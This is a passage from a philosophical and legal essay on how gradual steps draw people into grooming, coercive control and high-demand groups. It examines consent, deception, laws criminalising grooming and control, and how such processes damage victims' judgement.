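Having agreed before also makes refusal harder. Psychologists usually explain this by people's wish to be, and appear, consistent with what they have already done. Cognitive dissonance theory also claims that people change their attitudes to fit their behaviour, which is how Craven and colleagues explained the silence of some parents. In a standard test, people write an essay against their own opinion, and the theory predicts that those who felt free to refuse will move towards what they wrote. *A multilab replication of the induced compliance paradigm* (2024) concluded that this kind of experiment may not provide robust evidence for the theory. *When replication fails* (2024), the same team's reply to critics, adds that many other dissonance studies were too small to be reliable. People may still dislike contradicting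 themselves, but the claim that coerced or coaxed agreement reliably turns into belief now has weaker support than textbooks suggest.

Sunk costs are easy to confuse with exit costs, which a member incurs only by leaving. A member who has given a group ten years and her savings may feel that leaving would waste them, but if she cannot get them back either way, they are no reason to stay. Losing her friends in the group would be an exit cost, because she still has them. Telling her to disregard what she has already lost may be good advice about the savings, but it does not apply to the friends.

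A manipulator can also use a person's earlier agreement to argue that, having accepted the last step, she cannot object to one that is barely different. The two steps may indeed differ very little, but the same reasoning would take her from the first step to the last, so it cannot be sound at every step. It is persuasive because refusing now seems to imply that she was wrong to agree before. This can be worse for a child, because telling a parent about the latest secret may mean admitting to all the earlier ones. Prevention advice addresses this when it tells children that they will not be in trouble, whatever has already happened.

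### From the laboratory to abuse

Most of these experiments involve strangers who make one or two requests and have no further contact with the participants. No ethics committee would allow a test of whether small steps can lead someone into an abusive relationship, so the case for that link rests on analogy, which holds better in some respects than in others.

Laboratory experiments probably understate the effect in some ways. An experimenter follows a fixed script, whereas an abuser watches for resistance and retreats when it appears. Experiments last an hour, after which participants go back to their friends and family, and no experimenter has spent months becoming a participant's main source of affection. But the small average effects are not evidence that a long series of requests adds up to a large change. Few studies go beyond two requests, so if one small yes raises the chance of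 the next by a few percentage points, twenty of them might have a large effect or might have no more effect than one.

Recruitment into high-demand groups resembles the experiments most closely, because newcomers can usually still leave and the pressure on them is mainly social. Even for these groups, the best evidence that step size matters is testimony that members left when a group raised its demands too quickly.

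Coercive control depends less on these mechanisms, because fear of the consequences is often reason enough to comply. A woman who stops seeing her friends to avoid a night of abuse is not misjudging the size of a step, and it would be a mistake to explain her choice as a bias. Gradual change may still explain how she came to live with someone who could punish her, especially if the early requests seemed loving.

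The model fits children least well, because it describes someone who starts with a fairly clear idea of what is normal, which the steps then shift. A young child may not yet know what is normal between an adult and a child, and may learn a false version of it from the abuser. Asking what such a child would have refused at the start does not capture what the adult did to her, because she had no earlier standard for the adult to shift.

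## Does agreeing to each step amount to consent?

A young child's yes is clearly not consent, because she does not understand what the adult is asking for. But the woman who messages her partner from work and the guest who stays on for the seven-day seminar understand most of what people ask of them. If their agreement does not excuse what follows, there must be a different reason.

Agreement can fail to be valid consent because the person lacked the capacity to consent, because someone deceived them about something decisive, or because they agreed to one step but not to the whole series.

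### Who is able to consent

Rees and Ichikawa (2024), in *Sexual Agency and Sexual Wrongs*, reject most appeals to incapacity but accept that young children do not understand sex well enough to consent to it. Incapacity explains much less about adults. The bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock hold that the riskier a decision is, the more competence a patient needs before their consent counts. Rees and Ichikawa object that a doctor could then find patients competent only when they take the doctor's advice. Parents who hired deprogrammers risked the same mistake. They might think their daughter competent to choose a career or a husband but not to join the Unification Church, mainly because she had joined it.

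Calling a controlled partner incapable of choosing is also a mistake. Terri Friesen was able to choose, but her agreement to confess falsely was worthless as consent because of the choice the police gave her.

### A step or the series

Permission has limits. In *How not to think about the ethics of deceiving into sex*, Neil Manson imagines someone who leaves a note giving her flatmate permission to borrow her canoe this weekend. The note is real, but it does not permit a stranger to take the canoe. In the same way, a woman who agrees to one quiet evening at home has not agreed to the next, and an abuser who cites an early yes to justify a later step is wrong about what she agreed to.

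It is harder to say what is wrong when someone agreed to every step. Suppose a neighbour asks to borrow your car for the day, and asks again every day for a year. You would have refused a year's loan, but you say yes each morning. If you could have refused on any morning without consequences, he has been cheeky but has probably not wronged you. If he planned on a year from the start and told you each day that his own car was nearly mended, he deceived you. If he began to threaten you in March, your later agreement was not free. The lie or the threat is most of what makes the last two cases wrong.

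Some harms result only from the whole series of steps. Cancelling one evening with friends does not make a woman subordinate to her partner, and he never asks her to agree to see people only with his permission. So by agreeing to each cancellation, she did not give up her right not to be controlled this way. The same is true of a recruit who agrees to a weekend, then a week, then a season of fundraising, and finds that he has no money or friends outside the group.

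### Deception about a deal-breaker

A deal-breaker is a fact that would have made someone refuse if they had known it. In *Sex, Lies, and Consent* (2013), the philosopher Tom Dougherty argued that anyone who gets another person to have sex by hiding a deal-breaker does so without valid consent, even if the fact seems trivial, such as where the deceiver went to college or how he feels about pets. Dougherty reasons that we give up only the rights we intend to give up, so someone who would have objected to a feature of the encounter did not intend to permit an encounter with that feature. On this view, the deceiver wrongs the other person in the same way as someone who has sex with an unconscious person. Most people think lying about a job or hair colour is a much smaller wrong.

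Manson thinks the argument fails, partly because deal-breakers vary in strength. A woman who avoids older men might learn that a man she likes dyes his hair and decide that his age does not matter after all, but a devout woman who would rather die than sleep with someone outside her religion would never make an exception. Deception, like pressure, can influence a decision a little or completely, so it may invalidate consent only when the hidden fact is a strong deal-breaker.

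He also distinguishes agreeing on an assumption from agreeing on a condition. Suppose a woman leaves warm clothes in the street labelled for Bob, who she believes is homeless. Bob is actually a well-paid professor who dresses badly. He is puzzled but takes the clothes. She would not have left them had she known, but she did give them to Bob, so he has not stolen them. If the label had said that the clothes were for homeless people only, he would have had no right to them. Consent to sex is normally consent to a particular person, based on assumptions about what that person is like.

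But Bob did not cause her mistake. If he had dressed as a homeless man to get the clothes, he would have wronged her, and Manson's distinction would not excuse him. The example shows that not every false belief voids consent, which is all Manson claims. He does not say how strong a deal-breaker has to be, and notes that theories of coercion face the same difficulty.

English courts use a narrower test than either philosopher. According to the CPS's *Rape and Sexual Offences*, the Court of Appeal decided in *R v Lawrance* (2020) that a deception voids consent to sex only if it is closely connected with the physical act. A lie about wearing a condom meets this test, but a lie about being infertile does not. A man who had sex with a woman after hiding a history of beating his partners would presumably not be guilty of rape because of that deception, although for many women such a history would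 be as strong a reason as any to refuse him.

Deception explains why agreement can fall short of consent better in cult recruitment than in grooming or coercive control. A guest may agree to attend a workshop without knowing who runs it or that members sell flowers until late at night, and either fact might well have changed her decision. In relationships, there may have been no lie if the early warmth was sincere.

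Stepwise influence can also change what counts as a deal-breaker, a problem that Dougherty and Manson do not discuss. Someone who would have walked out if she had heard about the flower-selling in her first week may happily sell flowers in her second year. By then she knows the facts and approves of them, so nobody is deceiving her any longer. To condemn the group for deception, a critic has to argue that the lie in her first week produced her later approval.

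### The survivor's dilemma

Rees and Ichikawa's main examples are two people whom they describe as neither pressured nor misled. Lily, 15, believes she has freely chosen a sexual relationship with Kyle, 22. Taylor, a 20-year-old student, has an affair with Gregory, her married professor, who noticed her infatuation and encouraged it. Rees and Ichikawa condemn both men and support bans on relationships like these. They dispute only the usual explanation of why these relationships are wrong, which is that Lily and Taylor could not consent.

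Suppose Taylor realises at 30 that Gregory seriously wronged her in an affair she remembers wanting and choosing. If having sex with someone can wrong her only when she does not consent, Taylor cannot be right about both. She can trust her memory and conclude that he did nothing wrong, or she can keep her judgement that he wronged her and conclude that she had been incapable of consenting. Rees and Ichikawa call the second conclusion "agential demotion", because it treats a person who can consent as though she cannot. They think it gives her a false belief about herself and may lead her to distrust her own desires, leave decisions to other people and avoid good relationships later.

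Rees and Ichikawa argue against treating Taylor as simply mistaken about having consented, since people generally know better than outsiders whether they are consenting. They give less weight to a person's belief that nobody is mistreating her. A belief can be good evidence even when the opposite belief would not be, as with someone's belief that she is alive. Similarly, a survivor's judgement that a man wronged her is good evidence, but a victim's assurance that all is well is much weaker evidence, especially if the man has controlled what she knows.

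They also deny that Lily's age makes her incompetent to consent. We hold teenagers responsible for sexual assaults, and many people accept that a 15-year-old can make decisions about a relationship with someone her own age. If Lily is incompetent only when the other person is much older, her incompetence seems to depend on the relationship being wrong, which is what it was supposed to explain. Treating her agreement as irrelevant would also imply that Kyle's conduct would have been no worse if she had refused.

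So they conclude that some relationships are seriously wrong even though the victim consented. They are less sure why, but tentatively suggest that adults owe special care to children, and teachers to students, and that intimacy creates further duties. They also suggest that someone plausibly wrongs another person by arranging a situation that he has excellent reason to think she will rightly regret, whether or not the expected harm happens.

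The best reply is that consent can be invalid without any failing in the person who gives it. A shopkeeper who opens the till at gunpoint is competent, but the gun makes his agreement worthless. English courts can set aside a large gift from a client to her solicitor, even if she was sane and happy to give it, unless she gave it free of his influence, which independent advice can help to show. Nobody needs to doubt the client's mind, because the problem is the solicitor's position. Taylor's agreement might fail in the same way because of who Gregory is to her. Rees and Ichikawa ask what more Lily and Taylor would have had to do in order to consent. There was nothing more for them to do, because the obstacle was the position Kyle and Gregory were in. An invalid yes can still affect how grave a wrong is, so this reply does not imply that refusal would have made no difference.

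This gives Taylor a way out of the dilemma, since she can say that she chose the affair and that her choice did not excuse him. But her consent now fails because he owed her a duty that made the affair wrong, so the duty explains the wrong. Rees and Ichikawa seem right about that, and the remaining dispute is largely about the word "consent". The word still matters to survivors. A former cult member who remembers welcoming the brainwashing can more easily accept that the group had no right to rely on her enthusiasm than that she had no mind of her own.

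### How the law treats a child's yes

In English law, rape requires a lack of consent, and people consent if they agree by choice and have the freedom and capacity to make that choice. The CPS warns prosecutors that when someone has groomed a vulnerable person, "compliance can mask the lack of true consent". But grooming does not automatically void consent. In *R v Robinson* (2011), the Court of Appeal held that a jury could infer that an immature complainant had gone along unwillingly. In *R v C* (2012), where abuse began in childhood and continued after the complainant had grown up, the court accepted that her apparent consent as an adult should be judged in the context of the earlier grooming. This is about as close as English law comes to treating later agreement as the product of earlier steps.

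For children under 13, prosecutors need to prove only the sexual act and the child's age, because a child that young cannot legally consent. For those aged 13 to 15, CPS guidance describes consent as irrelevant to the main child sex offences, which is different from saying they cannot consent. Rees and Ichikawa point out that Canada's criminal code also says only that a child's consent is no defence.

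But sex with a child automatically counted as rape only if the child was under 13, as peers complained in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). For an older child, prosecutors had to prove that she had not consented. This could lead to the failures Baroness Doocey described in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026). Citing Baroness Casey's national audit of grooming gangs, she told the Lords that the authorities had dropped or downgraded cases because they wrongly saw victims as consenting or in love with their abusers.

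Parliament has since added offences of rape and other abuse of children under 16 for which, in Doocey's words, consent is "rightly irrelevant". The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also requires courts to treat grooming as making specified child sex offences more serious, even if the groomed child was not the victim of the offence, and to say so in open court. This has applied to convictions since 29 June 2026. Grooming that officials once mistook for a loving relationship therefore now counts against the adult at sentencing.

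### Punishing preparation

Most laws aimed at the three patterns avoid the dispute about consent by making liability depend on something else. The table compares some of them. New South Wales and Queensland made coercive control an offence in 2024 and 2025 respectively, and France made psychological subjection an offence in its own right in 2024. The American case is *Molko v. Holy Spirit Association*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1988.

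| Law | Intention | Repetition | Effect on the victim | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting a child after grooming (England and Wales) | To commit a sexual offence against the child | One earlier contact is enough | Not required | Not required |
| Controlling or coercive behaviour (England and Wales) | Not required, but the accused knew or ought to have known the effect | Required | Repeated fear of violence, or serious distress that disrupts daily life | Not required |
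| Coercive control (New South Wales) | To coerce or control | Required | Need only be likely | Not required |
| Coercive control (Queensland) | To coerce or control | Required | Harm need only be likely | Not required |
| Psychological subjection (France) | Deliberate conduct | Serious or repeated pressure, or techniques that can alter judgement | Serious damage to health, or a gravely harmful act or omission | Not required |
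| Fraud, as in *Molko* (California) | To make the person rely on the lie | Not required | Reliance that causes harm | Required |

None of these requires proof that the victim refused. The grooming offence does not require proof of grooming in the ordinary sense either. Under the *Sexual Offences Act 2003*, an adult commits it by meeting a child under 16, or travelling to do so, after earlier contact and intending to commit a sexual offence. The schedule *Sexual offences* (2010) extended the offence to cover arranging a meeting and cases where the child travels, and the *Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015* reduced the earlier contacts needed from two to one. The adult has a defence if he reasonably believes the child is 16 or over.

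Vermont's H.173, which took effect in July 2024, prohibits manipulating a child for the purpose of sexual contact. Vermont General Assembly's *Act No. 172* (2024), the official summary, explains that one statute covers children under 16 and another covers 16- and 17-year-olds, who are old enough to consent to sex. For the older group, the age difference or relationship makes the conduct criminal, so the law can protect them without treating them as incapable of consent.

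Offences like these punish people before the abuse has happened. The legal scholars Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner object that laws against preparation can criminalise innocent behaviour and deny people the chance to change their minds, which they should have if we respect them as responsible people. They also think that prevention, unlike punishment, has no built-in requirement to be proportionate.

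*On-Line Grooming and Preventive Justice* (Sorell, 2016) defends the English offence of meeting a child after grooming. People buy fertiliser for many innocent reasons, but travelling to meet a child with the intention of abusing her has no innocent purpose, and being near her makes an assault much more likely. The law still treats the adult as responsible, because he could have changed his mind before setting out, just as a bomb-maker could before assembling the bomb. Prevention can also be proportionate, since shops try to prevent theft without shooting shoplifters, and courts punish preparation less severely than abuse. Sorell adds that grooming can itself be harmful, for example when an adult blackmails a child with images of herself. Prosecutions between 2006 and 2012 were few, but most ended in conviction.

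Sorell was more doubtful about a hypothetical offence of introducing sexual content into an online conversation with a child. He argued that some adults who do this never intend to meet the child, and that many children recognise the danger and break off contact. A similar offence, sending a sexual communication to a child, became law in April 2017, according to IICSA, the national inquiry into child sexual abuse. Police recorded 7,062 of these offences in 2023/24, according to NSPCC figures in Thirtyone:eight's *Grooming (United Kingdom)* (2025), though these are reports and not convictions. Sorell's point that grooming is harmful before any meeting also supports the newer offence, and the children who do not break off contact most need its protection.

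### Making control a crime

In England, the offence of coercive control requires that the behaviour actually caused fear or serious distress. A woman who has come to approve of her partner's rules may feel neither, so the offence might not cover her. The test in New South Wales is whether a reasonable person would expect the behaviour to cause fear of violence or seriously restrict her daily life, whether or not it did. That test suits cases where the relationship has changed the woman's values. But prosecutors there must also prove that her partner intended to coerce or control her, which English prosecutors need not do.

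Tasmania has had a coercive control offence since 2004 but has rarely used it. Walklate and Fitz-Gibbon (2021), in *Why Criminalise Coercive Control?*, cite research that found the drafting of the law was to blame. In England and Wales, first hearings in magistrates' courts rose from 309 in the year to March 2017 to 1,177 two years later, and in 2018 there were 308 convictions in which coercive control was the main offence. Walklate and Fitz-Gibbon compare these figures with the 1.3 million domestic abuse-related crimes that police recorded in a year. Many of those crimes would not have been coercive control, so the comparison is weak evidence of how many cases the law missed, but they are right that a rise in prosecutions does not show that women are safer.

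Critics of making coercive control a crime accept that an offence can help a woman make sense of her experience and help courts see the pattern behind individual assaults. But they worry that police still look for incidents, and that officers who cannot tell abuser from victim may arrest both. For some women, particularly ethnic minority and Aboriginal women and women with disabilities, greater state involvement has also meant more official control over them and their children.

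Barlow and Walklate (2022), in *Criminalising Coercive Control*, quote a legal scholar who raises a further objection: if a court presumes that a coerced woman cannot make her own decisions, and overrides her wish to stay or not to testify, it does to her what her partner did. This is very close to agential demotion. A court can still convict a man for what he did without deciding that he caused her every choice, so the objection is not a reason to ignore coercion.

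### Recruitment and religious freedom

In 1979, members of the Unification Church approached David Molko, a recent law graduate, in San Francisco and denied having any religious connection. He learned the group's identity before he formally joined, so the church argued that the lie had not caused him to join. Molko replied that by then the church's methods had left him unable to decide freely, and the California Supreme Court held that a jury could consider whether this was true. The court did not find that the church had defrauded him, but it accepted that an early lie might still matter after the truth had come out, as critics of stepwise recruitment have to argue.

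The church also claimed religious freedom. The court held that the constitution protects belief absolutely but not all conduct, and that the church could keep recruiting if it did not hide who it was. The court did not let former members base false imprisonment claims on warnings that leaving would bring divine punishment, because those warnings were protected religious speech.

Since 2001, it has been a crime in France to exploit someone's psychological subjection to lead them to a gravely harmful act or omission. Since May 2024, it has also been a crime to put or keep someone in that state if this results in serious damage to their health or in such an act or omission. The basic penalty for either crime is up to three years in prison and a fine of €375,000. The victim's agreement is not a defence, since the subjection is supposed to explain why they agreed.

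The law against psychological subjection alarms defenders of minority religions. Introvigne and other critics regard psychological subjection as brainwashing under a legal name. Fasting, confession, night prayer and a vow of obedience could all count as techniques that alter judgement, and a judge would have to decide whether a believer's devotion was free. In a 2010 case about Jehovah's Witnesses in Moscow, the European Court of Human Rights observed that "mind control" has no generally accepted scientific definition.

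The French law requires serious harm, which protects most convents. But whether giving away one's savings is gravely harmful or holy depends partly on what one believes. Under *Molko*, a court mostly has to decide whether someone lied about checkable facts, which is much safer for religious freedom. However, this approach does not help people who joined an honest group that later made leaving ruinous, or people whose parents joined for them.

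## What does the process do to a person's judgement?

A French court trying someone for psychological subjection must decide what state the victim was in, but a psychiatrist may find no illness in a devoted follower. Two philosophers have recently suggested what could be wrong. Lauren Leydon-Hardy thinks victims stop trusting their own interpretation of events, and Joseph Metz thinks some stop seeing themselves as able to make decisions.

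### Learning to ignore unease

In her Prindle Institute for Ethics interview, Leydon-Hardy describes an invented case in which a professor offers to pay for a student to attend a conference she cannot afford, and asks her to keep the money secret. She tells him the secrecy makes her uneasy. The professor acts hurt and withdraws the offer. He then suggests they forget about it and offers her something else, such as writing a paper together.

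The secrecy matters even before she objects. If she could describe the offer to a friend, the friend might tell her to trust her instincts or that she was being silly. Either way, she would hear from someone with nothing to gain from her answer. If she keeps the secret, only the professor can help her interpret the offer.

His reaction then teaches her to keep her unease to herself. Immediately after speaking up, she has lost the conference and perhaps the goodwill of someone her career depends on. She may go home berating herself for ruining it. If something about the paper bothers her, she will remember what happened last time and say nothing. Leydon-Hardy adds that this silence does further harm, because some questions about the relationship never come up.

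The student makes an easy mistake in treating the professor's hurt as evidence that her worry was unfounded. A professor with something to hide has at least as much reason to act hurt as an innocent one, who could have told her to mention the money to anyone she liked. His reaction doesn't prove guilt either, because innocent people also resent suspicion. She has learned that he didn't welcome her worry but not whether it was right, so she still doesn't know how far to trust her unease.

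Leydon-Hardy calls this kind of damage epistemic infringement. It happens when one person in a relationship systematically breaks the norms that keep that kind of relationship healthy, so a single attempt to make someone doubt her memory would probably not count. In her 2021 chapter, she argues that the harm is more than a false belief, because it damages the victim's general ability to know and judge. Even if someone proved to the student that the secret funding was improper, she would still have learned to keep quiet when she felt uneasy.

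Leydon-Hardy describes a further harm when victims realise what happened. Many find that they helped argue themselves into it, and then doubt their own judgement and their ability to trust anyone else. Much of her evidence is public testimony from people abused by Larry Nassar, a doctor who worked with USA Gymnastics. This testimony shows that the self-doubt can be severe, but not how common it is or how long it usually lasts.

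### Knowing what abuse is

Rachael Denhollander, one of Nassar's victims, told the court she had assumed at the time that he did this to other girls too, because he had clearly done it many times. She thought that if it were wrong, they would have spoken up and someone would have stopped him. Nobody had stopped him, so she concluded that it was not abuse.

She understood what abuse was, but she wrongly assumed that other people would have acted. Kyle Stephens, whose family was close to Nassar, had tried to tell her parents about him when she was very young. Nassar responded with the gentleness people expect of a doctor and family friend, and her parents believed him.

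Leydon-Hardy contrasts this with hermeneutical injustice, Miranda Fricker's term for the injustice people suffer when they cannot make sense of their own experience because they have been excluded from shared ways of understanding the world. Fricker's example is Carmita Wood, who left her job at Cornell University because of a professor's repeated sexual advances. The term "sexual harassment" did not yet exist, and Wood could not explain to the unemployment office why she had left. Denhollander had the concept she needed, but when she used it to judge her own case, she concluded that it did not apply.

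Emma Dougherty (2023), in *Toward an Agential Conception of Hermeneutical Injustice*, thinks people can suffer hermeneutical injustice even when they have the concept that describes what is happening to them. She imagines Clare, who has seen advertisements for domestic violence services. Clare's wife, Sarah, threatens her and throws things but has never injured her, and Clare tells herself that she must have provoked it. Sarah has moved them far from Clare's family and monitors her calls, so nobody else gets a chance to question this explanation. Fricker holds that no individual commits hermeneutical injustice, but Dougherty argues that Sarah does, even if Sarah doesn't recognise herself as abusive.

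If Dougherty is right, some epistemic infringements are also hermeneutical injustices. But victims may still need different help. Clare needs to learn that abuse can happen without injuries, whereas it would have helped Denhollander more to know that another girl had complained.

Leydon-Hardy's description fits young children least well. Lo (2022), in *Hermeneutical Injustice and Child Victims of Abuse*, argues that many lack a concept of abuse because adults want to protect their innocence. Sexually abused children often report a tummy ache, for example, because they don't know what is wrong. Others have false ideas about abuse, such as that only unloving people abuse children. A child who believes this and has an affectionate abuser can reason correctly and still conclude that nothing is wrong.

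### Broken norms or exploited trust?

In the 2026 conference paper *A New Epistemic Theory of Grooming*, Andrea Sanders argues that Leydon-Hardy is wrong to define grooming by broken norms, because some groomers don't break any. For example, an uncle might groom his niece by taking her on trips, as many harmless relatives do.

Sanders thinks grooming consists in building up two kinds of trust and exploiting them. One is the belief that the groomer cares about your interests. The other, which Nguyen describes in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, is relying on something without questioning it, as a climber who trusts a rope stops thinking about whether it will hold. A student who trusted her professor in both ways might never feel uneasy, because she would take his request for secrecy as tact. Sanders's account would also explain why victims find it so hard to trust other people afterwards.

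But unquestioning trust is normal in good relationships. A child who questioned everything her mother did would be much worse off. The groomer does wrong by exploiting that trust, so on this account too, a lot depends on what he uses the relationship for.

Leydon-Hardy could reply that an uncle who befriends his niece in order to abuse her breaks a norm of family life, however proper each outing looks. Nassar seemed to follow the norms of a caring doctor while he violated them. With this reply her definition would still hold, but the broken norm would be as hard to see as the motive, and parents could not use it to recognise grooming.

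In *Epistemic infringement and the wrong of propagandizing* (2024, in a 2025 journal issue), Leydon-Hardy extends the view Sanders criticises to propaganda without answering her. She still defines the wrong by systematic violation of norms, in this case those between a speaker and an audience. Sanders lists Leydon-Hardy's 2025 work among her targets.

A 2026 paper by Leydon-Hardy, listed on PhilPeople, observes that people in the criminal justice system widely believe in norms that tend to elicit false confessions. An officer could follow those norms and still damage a suspect's judgement. Leydon-Hardy can allow for this because in the interview she refers to healthy norms, which need not be the ones people actually follow. She would need to explain what makes a norm healthy, and part of the answer may be that it protects people's trust from exploitation.

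### Unlearning how to decide

A student who has learned to distrust her unease about one professor may still manage the rest of her life well. Metz describes more extensive damage, which he calls unlearning agency. His main example is Heaven's Gate, whose members believed they could become aliens and travel to heaven by spaceship if they left their humanity behind.

Members had a notebook that prescribed how to do every task, including how big to make pancakes and how to twist spaghetti against a fork. Anyone who went on a mission had a "check-in partner" who supervised every phone call and conversation. Members wore the same gender-neutral clothes, took new names, nearly all with the same ending, and practised speaking in the same even voice. The leader once mocked a man for sounding too excited and masculine, and the man still struggled to speak in an interview decades later.

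Armies have detailed rules too, but Metz points out that modern soldiers also learn to solve problems when their officers are absent and to resist unlawful orders. Members of Heaven's Gate got no practice in making even small decisions, such as what to have for breakfast.

Metz calls this a "reverse agential education". Children normally learn that their choices matter and that other people will hold them responsible for those choices. These members learned that they were not competent to decide, and that they should not want to be individuals at all. Metz argues that believing you are a competent agent is part of being one, so people who lose the belief also lose some of the competence.

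Doubting one's own judgement does not always seem to make it worse, because a surgeon who doubts her ability may operate as well as a confident one. The effect is more plausible in Heaven's Gate, where members had come to think that independent thought could cost them eternity in heaven. Someone who thinks deciding for herself is dangerous will get little practice at it, however capable she is.

In 1994 and 1995, several of the men had themselves castrated to get rid of their sexual desires. They were so eager that they flipped a coin to decide who would go first. The group carried out the first operation itself, and when it went wrong, they stopped until they could find willing doctors. So they could still plan and wait. Metz accepts that people who unlearn their agency can usually still work out how to achieve a goal, but they may no longer ask whether it should be their goal.

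One member who wanted the operation saw a psychiatrist, who described his wish as authentic and long-standing, found no psychosis and recommended an alternative. The assessment may well have been accurate about his state of mind that day, but Metz worries about how he came to have the wish.

Metz draws on interviews, a documentary and other scholars' research, none of which compared members' judgement before and after they joined. Many people left Heaven's Gate, some with money from the group, so selection may explain part of the conformity among those who stayed. Stein observes that members of such groups can recover through a secret friendship by phone, or even by listening to banned music. This gives Metz's account some support, because it would be expected if members needed to regain a sense of themselves but surprising if they only needed their beliefs corrected.

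### Harming people who get what they want

The men wanted to be castrated and seemed to take pleasure in it. To say that the group harmed them, you need a view of what makes a life go well for the person living it.

Objective list theories hold that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them. If the list includes the ability to run your own life, the group harmed these men. Metz concedes that the harm is hard to explain under hedonism, which counts only pleasure and pain. Desire theories hold that your life goes well if you get what you want, but many count only desires that are informed and rational. Metz argues that nobody could rationally, or with full information, want to lose their agency. On this kind of theory, the group harmed the men through the way they came to want the operation, even though they got what they wanted.

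Critics who object to how the group teaches its beliefs do not need to show that castration is bad or that there is no spaceship. A group with ordinary, true beliefs could do the same damage if it taught them in the same way.

Heaven's Gate was fairly open about some of what it demanded. It told prospective members that they would have to overcome every human need and that "you have to lose everything". A woman might hear this, also learn about the notebook and the castrations, and join because she believes that giving up her own judgement is the way to heaven. Metz would hold her responsible for that choice because she still had her agency when she made it. He would not say the same of someone who went to a public meeting about UFOs and could not have foreseen what followed.

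Her case is harder for Metz's account of the harm. She is informed, so he has to say that her desire is irrational. If it is irrational to want to lose your agency whatever you believe, then agency seems to be good for people whether or not they want it, which makes it an objective good. If wanting to lose it can be rational, his argument doesn't show that the group harmed her. Metz is right that critics of most groups don't need an objective theory of what is good for people, because most recruits don't know what they are choosing. But to explain how a group harmed someone who joined knowingly, critics seem to need at least one objective good.

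They could reply that knowing the rules is different from knowing what it is like to live under them for three years. That is true, but it is also true of marriage and of entering a convent. The difference is a good reason to let people change their minds, but a woman who has unlearned her agency may be unable to change hers.

### Why approval at the end proves little

The philosopher Alfred Mele imagines Beth, whose balanced preferences are replaced overnight with those of Ann, a workaholic. *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility* (1000-Word Philosophy, 2019) gives a version in which Beth now wants to study and also wants to have that desire. If people are responsible for acting on any desire they endorse, Beth is as responsible for her long hours as Ann is, which many people find hard to believe.

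Harry Frankfurt, whose theory of endorsement is the best known, accepts the conclusion. Talbert (2009) defends a similar one in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*. He uses another version of the case, in which manipulation turns Beth into a psychological copy of the murderer Charles Manson. If she then injures someone out of malice, Talbert thinks it is reasonable to blame her, because her ill will is real wherever it came from.

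Talbert may be right that Beth is to blame for what she does with her new values, but the manipulator still had no right to give them to her. Her satisfaction with them doesn't count in the manipulator's favour either, since producing it was part of the manipulation.

Approval is evidence of a good outcome only if people would be less likely to approve of a bad one. Suppose 90% of those who stay in a group would say they were glad they joined if the group was good for them, and 80% would say so even if it was bad for them. If you first thought the group was equally likely to be good or bad for a member, hearing her say she is glad should raise your confidence that it is good for her only from 50% to about 53% (0.9 ÷ 1.7).

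Many philosophers who reject Frankfurt's view add a condition about a person's history. According to *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, some are concerned with values that people acquired in a way that bypassed their capacities to assess, endorse and sustain them critically. Beth acquired her new values this way, since she had no chance to consider them first. It is less clear that this happened to someone who attended a workshop, thought about it and chose to come back, because she used her capacities at every step.

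Sripada's *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?* describes a dispute about why manipulated people seem unfree. One explanation is that they lack ultimate control over what they do, and the other is that manipulation has damaged their psychological capacities. The second is more useful for understanding stepwise influence. The professor never bypasses the student's reasoning, but he leaves her less able to act on her conclusions.

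Mirja Pérez de Calleja has argued that autonomy also has an emotional condition. One reason to think so is that a person may reason well about everything except leaving, because the thought of it terrifies her. A member of Heaven's Gate might have been able to list the arguments against staying but unable to weigh them calmly, because he believed that doubt would cost him heaven. However, many people in ordinary religions also fear damnation, and a loving parent may be unable even to contemplate leaving a child, so strong emotion alone can't make someone's approval worthless. The fear would matter much more if a group had deliberately created it to keep members from thinking about leaving.

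### Doesn't every upbringing do this?

Nobody chooses the values they start with. A woman whose parents sent her to piano lessons as a child may be grateful at 30 partly because the lessons taught her to love music. If we dismiss people's approval whenever the process they are judging helped to produce it, we must dismiss her gratitude too, along with nearly everyone's approval of their own life.

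The objection defeats any theory on which people must have created their own values. But Talbert notes that some historical conditions require only that certain kinds of influence, such as brainwashing, are absent from a person's past. The pianist can meet such a condition, but its defenders have to say which influences it excludes without simply listing the ones they dislike.

Metz's contrast between education and its reverse suggests one way to do this. A decent upbringing leaves a child better able to question it as she gets older, even if her parents would rather she didn't. The pianist knows people who hate music, and she could have given it up at 16 with little loss. She has had many chances to stop feeling grateful, so we can give her gratitude some weight.

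Some sincere upbringings do badly on this test. Emma Dougherty discusses Abby Stein, a transgender woman who grew up in a Hasidic community in Brooklyn without learning English or using the internet. As a child, Stein thought nobody else in the world felt as she did, and she found out otherwise only as an adult, when she secretly went online with a borrowed tablet. Dougherty accepts that a minority community may have good reasons to keep apart from the wider culture. So the test can count against parts of an upbringing without condemning all of it, even if nobody meant harm.

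The test isn't neutral either, because it treats the ability to question as important, and some traditions rank that ability below obedience. But people can pass it without rejecting obedience, as a nun does if she can still assess her convent's plans.

### Looking back

Many people who leave later condemn what they once approved of. If their approval proved little, it may seem unfair to believe their condemnation, since their experiences shaped that too.

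The main reason to give former members' accounts more weight is that these people usually know more. They remember what the group was like from the inside, and have since learned what it hid and heard what other people think of it. They can also report checkable facts, such as what recruiters told them, which matter however they feel now. Metz notes that Zablocki collected similar accounts from former members of different groups, none of whom had belonged to an anticult organisation. They are therefore less likely to have all learned the same story from campaigners.

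But the people who speak out are a selected group judging in hindsight, and some may have learned how to describe their experience from whoever helped them leave. Blaming manipulation can also be comforting, since it makes joining seem less of a personal failure. Comfort does not seem to explain the accounts of the survivors Leydon-Hardy describes, who were horrified to find that they had taken part in the reasoning that kept them from leaving.

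Someone can also reject a group without rejecting her decision to join it. The former members at the meeting Barker described still said they had joined because they liked the ideology. Their relatives had no more right to overrule them than the group would have had.

So the conditions under which a person judges the group matter more than whether she judges it before or after leaving. A current member who knows the facts, has friends outside and could leave without losing her family deserves to be believed when she says she is happy. But if a former member depends on a new group that welcomes only one version of her story, we should treat her account with some of the caution we would apply to a current member's.

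Helpers can supply missing information without telling a survivor what to conclude. Dougherty volunteered at a domestic violence shelter, where clients often doubted that they had suffered abuse because they could not remember an incident or explain why they had not fought back. She told them that memory gaps and freezing are common reactions to violence. The clients could still judge for themselves what had happened, but they no longer had to treat a memory gap as proof that they had not been abused.

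## Which features make these patterns wrong?

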